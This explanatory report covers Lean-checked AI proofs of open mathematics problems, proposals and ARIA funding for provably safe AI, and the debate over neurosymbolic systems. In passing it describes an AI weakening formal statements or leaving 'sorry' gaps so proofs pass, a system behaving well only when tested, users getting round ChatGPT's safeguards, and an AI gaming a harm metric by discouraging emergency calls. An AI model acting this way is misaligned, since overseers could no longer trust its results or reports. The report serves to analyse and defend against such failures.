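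Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be sound, but someone who wants to build on a particular theorem needs to know that that theorem is true. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, writes that a young researcher can't tell whether a topic is finished or will reopen when somebody finds a mistake. A computer can check a Lean proof without anyone reading the argument, so Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

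OpenAI handled its next results more carefully. In late October it claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any program can solve certain logical problems. The supposed new algorithm counts the assignments that satisfy a formula, a task closely related to the counting that makes DeepProbLog slow. Three specialists, two of whom had helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to coordinate the checking. Inc. Russia reports that, at their request, OpenAI immediately published a Lean version along with the text.

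Another claim from the same day concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists studies it, so nobody else can assess the claim yet. The committee has said that it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof.

### What Lean does not check

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means, just as it can't check a definition in physics. The two meanings can differ in small ways that are hard to see. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for whole numbers from 0 upward, so the statement "n − 1 is less than n" is false in Lean when n is 0, although it looks obviously true.

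A formal statement can also be weaker than the original question. Suppose a problem asks for all numbers with some property, and the answer is 19. A full solution shows that 19 has the property and that no other number does. If the formal statement is only that any number with the property must be 19, a proof of it need not show that 19 has the property. The statement would be true even if no number had it. In a discussion from the Lean community (2022), people raised this kind of objection to an AI system's Olympiad solution, which included no proof that 19 worked.

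A mistranslation that is harmless in AlphaProof's training can invalidate a contest result. In 2024, people translated the contest problems by hand.

An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof can also make the task easier without anyone noticing. It might change a definition, add an assumption or leave a gap with the word `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warns that people new to Lean may trust an AI-written proof just because it compiles. The remedy is to keep the theorem statements in separate files and have a program check the finished proofs against them. *FrontierMath Erdős* does this, and counts a problem as solved only if a tool called Comparator accepts the submission.

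People still have to read the separate statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions, such as the inequality of Ramanujan's that the proof about unit fractions uses without proving. But this is far less work than reading the proof. LeanMarathon's formalization of one paper takes up 8,513 lines of Lean, and a reader who trusts Lean can skip nearly all of them. Readers can skip less in fields where the definitions are long, and *FrontierMath Erdős* leaves out problems that would need more than short additions to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

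Lean also does not check whether a proof credits the sources of its ideas. All ten of the August results came with Lean proofs, but according to experts cited by Scientific American, two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This contradicted OpenAI's claim that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

Finally, the formal proof may differ from the proof in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues, who compared the two versions of the Navier–Stokes solution and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but Lean has not verified the paper's argument,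 and mathematicians who want to learn the method from the paper still have to check it themselves.

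## Proposals to require proofs of safety for advanced AI

Lean can check a proof completely because the theorem is stated formally from the start. Some researchers want AI developers to prove that an advanced system will not cause serious harm, which is much harder to state formally. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of such proposals. Its 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. They argue that AI in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that developers should have to show that it does.

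Proponents want proofs mainly because tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a capable system might recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposed guarantee has three parts. A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's output. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

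The checks on software agents did not need a world model because their rules, such as "Never refund more than $500," applied to the tool calls themselves. Checking a rule like "Never cause a customer serious harm" requires predicting what will happen after the call.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
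|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | none, or a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | cause-and-effect models, learned by a program or audited by experts | a model proved to agree with the laws of physics, or a proof that holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | none, human judges' impressions, or plain English that an AI interprets | hand-written rules for limited properties, or logic that relies on networks to recognize its terms | hand-written rules for broad properties, and finally everything that people want |
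| Verifier (0–10) | no check, or ordinary tests | automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every input if they ran forever | a known share of cases covered, a proven limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that people can read |

The proposal counts only the top three levels of verifier as giving a strong guarantee. Under the proposal, AI would probably write most of the proofs. This AI could train on mathematics and computer science alone and interact only with a theorem prover, so it would learn little about the outside world.

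A higher level is not necessarily safer in practice. Level 4 specifications, which use networks to connect words such as "pedestrian" to sensor data, rank above simple hand-written rules at level 3. But these networks may have learned a reasoning shortcut, like the one that led a network to report pedestrians as red lights.

### Screening an order for DNA

One of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues outline is a check on laboratories' orders for DNA, some of which could help someone make a pathogen. With invented numbers, it could work like this:

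1. The specification forbids the company to make any sequence with more than a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to serious harm.
2. The world model relates the structure of a molecule to disease, and includes the uncertainty about that relation.
3. The verifier calculates an upper limit on the risk of the sequence in the order.
4. If the limit is one in ten million, the company makes the sequence. If the verifier can only prove a limit of one in a thousand, the company refuses.

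The refused sequence may be harmless, because the true risk can be far below the upper limit that the verifier could prove. A poor world model would therefore block a lot of useful research. A world model that was wrong but assigned high confidence to its predictions would be worse, because the company would make a dangerous sequence and have a proof that it was safe.

A simpler check refuses any sequence that contains a stretch of DNA from a pathogen on a list. Without a model of disease, engineers could still prove that the software does this. Dalrymple and colleagues say that building machines that provably can't make certain pathogens doesn't require a complex specification. But the check would pass a pathogen that isn't on the list, and it wouldn't stop a customer who ordered harmless-looking pieces from several companies and joined them.

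### What verifiers prove about neural networks

Researchers can already prove some properties of trained networks. Suppose a tiny network helps keep a car in its lane. Its input x is the car's position relative to the center of the lane, between −1 and 1, and its output is a steering force that must never exceed 1.5. The network has two neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The steering force is their sum.

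The quickest method calculates a range for each neuron's output, as in the explanations of image classifiers. Here both outputs are between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, because the method doesn't use the fact that the two neurons are never active together.

A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line. The first neuron never exceeds (1 + x)/2 and the second never exceeds (1 − x)/2. When we add the two lines, x cancels and the total is 1, which proves that the force stays below 1.5.

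Splitting the problem into cases also works. The second neuron is off if x is at least 0, the first is off if x is at most 0, and the force is at most 1 in both cases. Verifiers combine the two methods by computing linear bounds and splitting only where the bounds are too loose. But each neuron they split can double the number of cases.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest annual contest between programs that verify neural networks. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics card, adjusts their slopes to tighten them as much as possible, and then splits the problem into smaller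 cases.

A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one, or to find a counterexample. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The time limits for one set of tasks can total at most six hours, or 3.6 minutes per image for 100 images. The best tool on each set scores 100 however many tasks it solved, so the overall ranking doesn't show what share of the properties any tool could prove.

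The networks range from one with a few hundred neurons, in a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, almost 1,300 times as many. At two bytes each, its weights alone would take up nearly 15 times the memory of the largest graphics card in the competition. Companies rarely publish the size of their newest models.

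Besides size, another obstacle is that a proof about one image covers only that image and its close neighbors. Requests for help with a weapon do not fit in such a small region, because people can phrase them in many different ways. Even if a verifier proved that a chatbot's answer stays the same when a user changes a few letters, the answer could still be harmful.

These proofs also describe a slightly idealized network. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues therefore created a separate category for counterexamples that break a property on the reference software only if an error of up to 0.0001 is allowed. They acknowledge that borderline cases can still change with numerical details of how the network runs. This discrepancy matters only near the boundary of a property, but it arises even though the verifier has access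 to the complete network, whereas a world model has to describe things that nobody can inspect so completely.

### Models of biology and people

Critics consider such a world model unattainable for the threats that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He argues that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that one type of proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and that about 40 percent of the RNA in humans is unknown.

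Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They are confident that current physics is accurate in the relevant conditions, but note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which have to come from data.

People are at least as hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself be a general artificial intelligence. They suggest listing what a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check every possibility. This method is sound, but its value depends on the list. No car can be proved safe at normal speeds if the list includes a pedestrian who may jump in front of it at any moment, but a proof that leaves out this possibility doesn't cover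 a child who runs into the road.

They have three replies to the broader objection. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. The second is that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and if that is possible, so are accurate world models. The third is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

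The third reply is the strongest, because a regulator can dispute an assumption that is stated explicitly. The second is weaker than it seems, because a dangerous AI might have an accurate model of the world somewhere in its weights, but the proposal needs a model that people can inspect and trust. A guarantee also has to cover every plan an attacker could try, since the attacker needs only one that works.

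The first reply comes with a formula. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the model is wrong at most once in a million decisions. The proof then guarantees a safe hour's drive with a probability of about 96.5 percent. To guarantee that at most one hour in a million goes wrong, the model could be wrong only about once in 36 billion decisions. The car would usually do better, because most model errors don't cause an accident. But someone has to establish the model's error rate, ε, by observation, so the proof can't replace testing the world model.

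Monitoring reduces the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to compare the world model's predictions with what happens and to hand control to a simpler backup system when the two differ. For a car, the backup would have to pull over, since switching off the controller on a motorway is also dangerous. This protects against errors that show up early enough for the backup to respond, but it helps little with a DNA sequence whose effects appear only after somebody has used it.

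### Writing down what counts as harm

Writing the specification would be hard even with a perfect world model. For example, a specification might forbid a chatbot from giving harmful advice, but whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and how, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to determine what it believes.

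A measurable substitute for harm may stop reflecting actual harm once a capable system optimizes for it. For example, if the specification measured harm by the number of emergency calls, an AI could satisfy it by persuading people not to call. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable.

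One way around the difficulty of formally specifying each part is to specify the behavior of the whole system. Engineers can formally define a collision, for example, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. The proof then needs an assumption about how often the camera system misses people, so testing is still needed.

Another approach is to prove more limited claims. Researchers on both sides of the debate agree that verified software is worth having. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the network into Python code, and his team used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He calls this a toy example. Addition also has an exact specification, unlike a goal such as "harmless advice".

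Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software. He objects to treating this as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself, and thinks developers who offered only verified tools could not compete with those who offered generally capable AI.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Its first director was David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original plan was to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. Like a shield, it would let through only actions with a proof of safety. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with a gatekeeper.

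The programme first funded theory and tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which aim to create formal languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A further call, announced in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offered £14.2 million for the software and its user interfaces. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

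Then ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, which would have given £18 million to one nonprofit organization, and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had expected to select no winner anyway. Frontier models were improving faster than he had predicted, so he thought most of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon exist without it.

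ARIA then made a larger change, dropping a planned second round of funding for applications such as energy networks and turning to cybersecurity. By May 2026, Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, had replaced Dalrymple as director. In ARIA's revised plan of that month, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann attributes the change to progress that had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI "might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper cannot protect against an AI that people can use without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

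The programme now mainly uses AI to prove that other software is secure. ARIA has given £22 million to eight projects, whose targets include AI-agent containment systems and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Focusing on such software avoids the worst problems with world models and specifications. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's case for the change, mentions a version of the compression library zlib in Lean with a proof that decompressing a compressed file restores the original data. That property can be stated in one line, without a theory of human behavior.

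There is also older evidence that such proofs work outside the laboratory. Ammann cites HACMS, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The proofs became much more expensive as systems grew, and ARIA is betting that AI can lower the cost. Proofs about software assume that the hardware behaves as described, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips.

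ARIA's results outside cybersecurity are modest so far. The team working on its featured application, medicine supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses, which it is now developing and testing with companies. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it could still produce a system that controls something physical with a safety guarantee. But the change of plan is a setback for the original proposal, because even its leading supporters no longer expect the world to adopt gatekeepers in time.

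### Laws, company rules and safety cases

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks provable, or at least quantitative, limits on its risks. He compares this with the ban on selling drugs without such limits. The comparison supports only the requirement for quantitative limits, because drug companies provide statistics from clinical trials rather than proofs of safety from the laws of chemistry.

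His rule is a proposed law. Dalrymple and colleagues describe company practice in 2024 as relying on independent tests and on experts who try to provoke bad behavior. They also discuss Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, a voluntary framework from 2023 that sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. A company can use these levels to decide how careful to be, but they don't by themselves require it to prove anything.

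A regulator could instead ask for a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A proof can be part of a safety case but is rarely all of it. For the DNA company, the main claim might be that its machines will not make any known pathogen. To support this, the company could argue that the software rejects every sequence on the list, that the machines run this software, and that the list is complete. A proof could make the first of these claims nearly certain, but the second would need tests and the third would need the judgment of biologists.

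Dalrymple and colleagues call for a safety case with quantitative guarantees, and accept that its arguments may be empirical, theoretical or both. In their example, an autonomous car drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and they conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still pass this test 37 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below that level, a regulator would need about three million miles without a failure. The result would also hold only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers, for instance, might become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars.

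Logic can strengthen this kind of evidence. If two detectors each miss one dangerous object in a thousand, and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a million. But if both fail in the same fog, they might still miss one in a thousand. A safety case has to state the assumption of independence, so that an inspector knows to check whether conditions such as fog could make both detectors fail at once.

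Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as their main historical precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4 percent per decade. They attribute the improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering. This is a good reason to demand calculations as well as tests, but engineers made bridges safer without machine-checked proofs that covered everything a bridge might encounter.

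Proofs do have the advantage that anyone can check them without trusting the developer, which matters to regulators and to governments that distrust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which countries were more willing to ratify when they could verify each other's compliance. Ammann points out that a regulator who receives a valid proof also needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system the company is actually running.

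## The debate over how logic and learning should be combined

The proposals for provable safety assume that people can write down a world model and a specification in explicit symbols. Many AI researchers doubt that this is the way to build capable systems. Their debate mixes up several disagreements. Some dispute whether an intelligent system needs explicit symbols at all. Others accept symbols but disagree about whether logic should shape a network's training or stay in a separate program. Researchers also disagree about whether the knowledge should come from experts, language models or data.

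### Does intelligence need explicit symbols?

The boldest claim for symbols is the *knowledge representation hypothesis*, which Delgrande and colleagues quote from Brian Smith. According to the hypothesis, any intelligent machine contains parts that meet two conditions:

1. Outside observers naturally read these parts as statements of what the machine knows.
2. The parts play an essential role in causing the behavior that displays this knowledge, whether or not anyone reads them that way.

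The sentence "Anna is allergic to penicillins" in the prescribing program meets both conditions, since people can read it and deleting it changes the program's answer. The same words in a programmer's comment would meet only the first, because the program ignores comments. The weights of a large network clearly cause its behavior, but people don't naturally read them as statements.

Researchers may yet find parts of a network that people can read in this way. Supporters could then argue that the network confirms the hypothesis, even though no engineer wrote the statements. So the hypothesis could be true without giving anyone a reason to build knowledge bases by hand. Delgrande and colleagues seem undecided about it. In their summary, they endorse the view that any general theory of intelligence needs declarative representations, and call this the majority opinion. A few pages later, they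 call the question open and note that connectionists, who explain intelligence by networks of simple units, disagree.

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, make a more practical case. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for hybrids of networks and symbols for 25 years. He and Vaishak Belle think that logic fails on its own because people can't write down everything that matters, few statements are true without exception, and images contain too much data. (A black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels needs only 256 propositions, one per pixel, not the 2²⁵⁶ they give, which is the number of possible images.) In their view, networks fail on their own because they need a lot of data, don't easily take in expert knowledge, can break constraints, and do badly when conditions differ from those in training.

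Their point about constraints is well supported, for example by the grid paths that stayed invalid after training with a penalty. Their point about reasoning is out of date. They call language models' mathematical reasoning brittle and cite a study from 2022, but by 2025 models could solve five of six Olympiad problems without a proof checker. Networks' lack of guarantees is now a better argument for hybrids than an inability to reason.

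In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives the best-known argument against building in knowledge. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation have been the most effective by a large margin, and he attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. Sutton also thinks that the contents of minds are endlessly complex. He therefore argues that researchers should build in only methods for discovering knowledge, and leave out their own ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

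Sutton's argument is against hand-written knowledge more than against symbols. A SAT solver is a general method that can solve harder problems with more computing power, so his reasoning doesn't rule it out. AlphaProof could satisfy both sides. It relies on a symbolic proof checker, as Marcus recommends, but it learned how to find proofs from a huge number of its own attempts. Sutton's history is also about performance, and a record of good performance isn't enough for a company that must guarantee that its agent never pays a refund above $500.

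Marcus also names Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as an opponent, and writes in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Hinton "wrongly disparaged" neurosymbolic researchers for years. This is an opponent's account and includes none of Hinton's reasons, so it shows little more than that the two men disagree.

The same caution applies to a report that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has changed his mind. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus says that LeCun's "180 is now complete" because he has joined a company working on reasoning and world models. But Marcus says only that the company "sounds like" a neurosymbolic one, and he quotes no statement in which LeCun accepts symbolic methods. The change of position is unconfirmed, and someone can decide that language models are not enough and still prefer another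 kind of network to logic.

### What the Tower of Hanoi experiment tested

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tufts University, compared two ways of controlling a simulated robot arm on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that uses blocks. In the original puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Marcus has promoted the study as evidence for hybrids.

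One system was π₀, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The researchers trained one copy to respond to "Play Towers of Hanoi" and a second to follow single commands, such as "Pick the blue block". They gave the second copy a correct plan one command at a time.

In the hybrid, a learned detector located the blocks, a symbolic planner chose the sequence of moves, and small networks carried out each move. A symbolic planner has a list of *operators*, each with preconditions and effects. An operator for placing a block might require that the gripper is holding the block and that nothing smaller is underneath. Its effect is that the block is in the new place. The planner searches for a sequence of operators that leads from the start to the goal.

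| | VLA, one instruction | VLA, given a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single moves completed | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Three-block games completed | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four-block games completed | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy used in training (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |

(Duggan and colleagues say that they averaged each result over 50 attempts, but 95 percent of 50 is not a whole number, so some of the counts must have been different.)

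The winning hybrid learned its planner's rules, called operators, from 50 demonstrations of stacking, none of which showed a full game. People had labeled the steps in these demonstrations, and the data specified which transitions between stacking tasks were feasible. A logic solver then found a set of operators that fitted the labeled steps. The VLAs trained on 300 longer demonstrations without these labels. So people gave the hybrid much of the structure from which it inferred the rules, though they did not write the rules for it.

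The three-block result has less to do with planning than it seems, because differences in how reliably the systems handle single blocks are enough to explain nearly the whole gap. The game takes seven moves. If the VLA with one instruction completes each move with a probability of 0.87, and the moves are independent, it should finish 38 percent of games. It actually finished 34 percent. The same calculation gives 93 percent for the hybrid, which finished 95 percent, and 3 percent for the VLA with a plan, which finished none. The moves weren't fully independent, since failures clustered early in the game, but Duggan and colleagues also blame the VLA's failures mainly on inaccurate movements. The VLA failed every game even when it received a correct plan, so the lack of a plan can't have been the only problem.

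The four-block game is better evidence for explicit rules. It takes 15 moves, so the first VLA should have finished about 12 percent of games if its only errors were in movement. It finished none, because it tried to repeat the three-block game. The VLA with a plan did the same, although its instructions told it to put the first block somewhere else. The hybrid's operators apply to any number of blocks, so its planner needed no retraining.

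Testing the effect of symbolic planning alone would have meant replacing only the hybrid's planner and keeping its detector and movement networks. Duggan and colleagues did not do this, but they ran a similar test. They showed GPT-5 images of the start and the goal, explained the rules, and asked for a plan. It gave an optimal plan 84 percent of the time. If the movement networks then succeeded 95 percent of the time, the combination would finish about 80 percent of three-block games, much closer to the hybrid's success rate than to the VLA's. Two small vision-language models never produced a valid plan. Duggan and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are unreliable planners, which is fair for the three they tested. But the jump from 0 to 84 percent with a much larger model is also what Sutton would predict, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

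Other systems have combined general models with explicit records of the scene. *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot whose language and vision models maintain a *scene graph*, a list of the objects and their relations. The robot completed the Tower of Hanoi in multiple trials with different starting and final positions.

Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reads the Tufts results as showing that VLAs work "fine" on small puzzles and break down on larger ones, though a 34 percent success rate on three blocks is poor. He sensibly cautions that the hybrid was built for this one purpose, and that a general system would have to work out what each task requires. This caveat also applies to the energy figures. The hybrid used about 80 times less energy in training than either VLA, but that figure excludes human labeling, which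 somebody would have to repeat for a new task.

### Is Claude Code neurosymbolic?

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that lets the language model Claude read, write and run software. In 2026 Marcus called it the biggest advance since the language model and argued that it is an example of neurosymbolic AI. He based this on leaked source code, in which a central file called `print.ts` has 3,167 lines. Marcus describes the file as largely a big if-then conditional with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. He considers this classical symbolic AI that the field's founders would have recognized.

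But almost all software contains if-then branches. A knowledge base describes a domain without fixing how a program will use the description. Delgrande and colleagues contrast this with the procedural approach, in which a system, such as an operating system, is a collection of specific commands. A program can use the sentence about Anna's allergy to help refuse a prescription, explain the refusal or find other drugs to avoid. A branch such as "if the user presses Escape, stop the current task" does one thing at one point in a program, and no reasoning procedure derives new conclusions from it.

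If such branches were enough, nearly every product with a neural network in it would be neurosymbolic, including a chatbot that blocks messages containing certain words, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Belle and Marcus raise a similar question in a footnote, asking whether adding a Python interpreter to a language model counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver. They call it a nuanced point and don't discuss it further.

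Marcus has a stronger case when he says that whenever a language model runs code, the code does an important part of the work. A Python program does arithmetic exactly, which helped models with the hard tax questions. Claude Code is therefore a good example of a model with exact tools, but that doesn't make the program around the model a knowledge base. LeanGuard's policies are much closer to one, because people can state and prove properties of a whole policy.

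Marcus also claims that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. To support this, he would need to compare the same program with a weaker and a stronger model, or the same model with and without the program, but he does neither. In his post on the Tufts study, he singles out "version 4.6" as impressive. That is a version number of the Claude models, so a better model may partly explain why he was impressed.

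### Kautz's six types

Henry Kautz, a computer scientist now at the University of Virginia, presented the most widely used classification of neurosymbolic systems in a lecture in 2020. It sorts systems by how the two parts are arranged:

| Type | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | a language model that translates text |
| 2 | A symbolic program runs the search and a network guides it | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
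| 3 | A network and a symbolic program exchange results | DeepProbLog |
| 4 | Symbolic examples train a network | a network trained on equations and their solutions |
| 5 | Rules become part of the training loss | semantic loss |
| 6 | A network does symbolic reasoning internally | a goal for research |

Kautz originally put types 4 and 5 under one heading. He later separated systems that compile knowledge into the weights from those that compile it into the loss, as *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) explains. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) calls type 2 loosely coupled, because its network and search program remain distinct, and type 5 tightly coupled. It also notes that some people would find it a stretch to count ordinary deep learning, which is type 1, as neurosymbolic.

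*Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2021) objects that Kautz does not describe the internal architecture of his types. DeepProbLog is in type 3 and semantic loss is in type 5, yet Belle and Marcus point out that the two do essentially the same thing when they calculate how to adjust a network. They differ after training, when DeepProbLog still applies its rules and a network trained with semantic loss does not. Someone who has to guarantee that a rule holds needs to know whether the system still applies it when it runs, and can't reliably tell from the type number.

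### Inside the network or outside it

Tight coupling lets the rules guide the network's training. DeepProbLog, for example, learned to recognize digits from examples labeled only with their sums. A separate program that does the addition only after training can't guide the network in this way. Tight coupling can also help a system generalize. Marra and colleagues cite a system, trained jointly with rules, that predicted the best next move in the Tower of Hanoi and generalized from fewer disks to more. A separate planner like the Tufts hybrid's is therefore not the only way to get this result.

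Using logic during training slows it down and risks reasoning shortcuts. If the rules exist only in the loss function, they also can't be inspected or edited afterwards, so a hospital that changed its allergy rule would have to retrain the classifier.

With loose coupling, the hospital could change the rule in a minute and replace the classifier without touching the rule. Engineers can test each part separately. People can also follow the reasoning from the symbols to the answer and correct a wrong symbol. Marra and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the symbolic part explicit, but they add that such an explanation doesn't show how the network arrived at its symbols. Guarantees for the separate parts also don't automatically extend to the whole system. Loose coupling can hurt performance too, because a network trained without a rule can respond badly to it, as when Pac-Man stood still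 until a ghost caught him.

Robotics researchers are trying both designs. *NS-VLA* (2026) builds a plan into the model that moves the robot. It turns an instruction into a list of basic steps, and a pointer tracks the current step and advances only when the conditions for the next one hold. On a real arm, it completed 60 of 100 trials, compared with 40 for another vision-language-action model. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) leaves more to an outside program, which keeps track of the possible actions while it searches for a plan. With this program, models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did substantially better than larger ones that chose actions directly from images. The two systems did different tasks, so these results don't show which design is better.

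Kautz thinks a loose connection is enough to start with. In an abstract printed in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), he argues that a language model with access to theorem provers and planners already achieves a "base-level integration" of intuitive and deliberate reasoning. Most systems that companies have deployed or tested since then follow this pattern. It is also easier to adopt, because companies can add a solver to a model they can't afford to retrain.

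### What has to be differentiable, independent or small

Marra and colleagues, who work in the field and have an interest in defending it, say that some objections to tight coupling rest on misunderstandings. One is the belief that the symbolic part must be differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a tiny change in that part's input would change its output. Networks learn from such calculations, and a solver that answers only yes or no doesn't allow them.

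The symbolic part doesn't have to be differentiable, however. In the digit task, any program that can work out the corrected probabilities for the digits can supply them as the network's training targets, so only the network needs to be differentiable. Another method, *abductive learning*, uses logic to correct the network's reading. If the network reads 3 and 4 but the sum is 8, the program might change the reading to 4 and 4 or to 3 and 5 and train the network on that, though it may pick the wrong correction. A third method calls the solver several times with slightly different inputs and uses the changes in its answers as a rough guide for training the network.

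The second misunderstanding is that a system's concepts must be statistically independent. The car's separate predictions were independent in this way, which kept it from representing its uncertainty about red lights and pedestrians. DeepProbLog can avoid this problem by using a single random choice between "light" and "pedestrian", each with a probability of one half, and rules that derive the concept from the outcome. One of the two is then always present, so the car always stops. However, the engineer has to think of this, and separate predictions are easier to program.

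The third is that these methods can't scale, and here Marra and colleagues are only partly convincing. They acknowledge that exact calculation remains hard in the worst case. Their best counterexample is protein design, where a system trains on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. It uses a *pseudolikelihood*, which replaces the probability of the whole sequence with the probability of each amino acid given all the others. A sequence of 1,000 positions with 20 possible amino acids at each has 20¹⁰⁰⁰ variants, but the pseudolikelihood needs only 20,000 local probabilities. However, the pseudolikelihood is an approximation, and a solver still has to find the final sequence. The example shows that some large problems are manageable, but it doesn't show that applying a rule about pedestrians in city traffic would be.

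### Who should supply the knowledge

An exception to the hospital's rule might let a patient take penicillin if a later test has ruled out the recorded allergy. A doctor who writes the rules by hand will include the exception if she remembers it. A language model that extracts the rules from a guideline may miss the exception if it appears many pages after the main rule, as happened with the airline's refund policy. A program that learns from past cases will find it only if the data include enough such patients and their tests. Amel argues more generally that learning creates no information and only restates what the observations contain, often with some loss.

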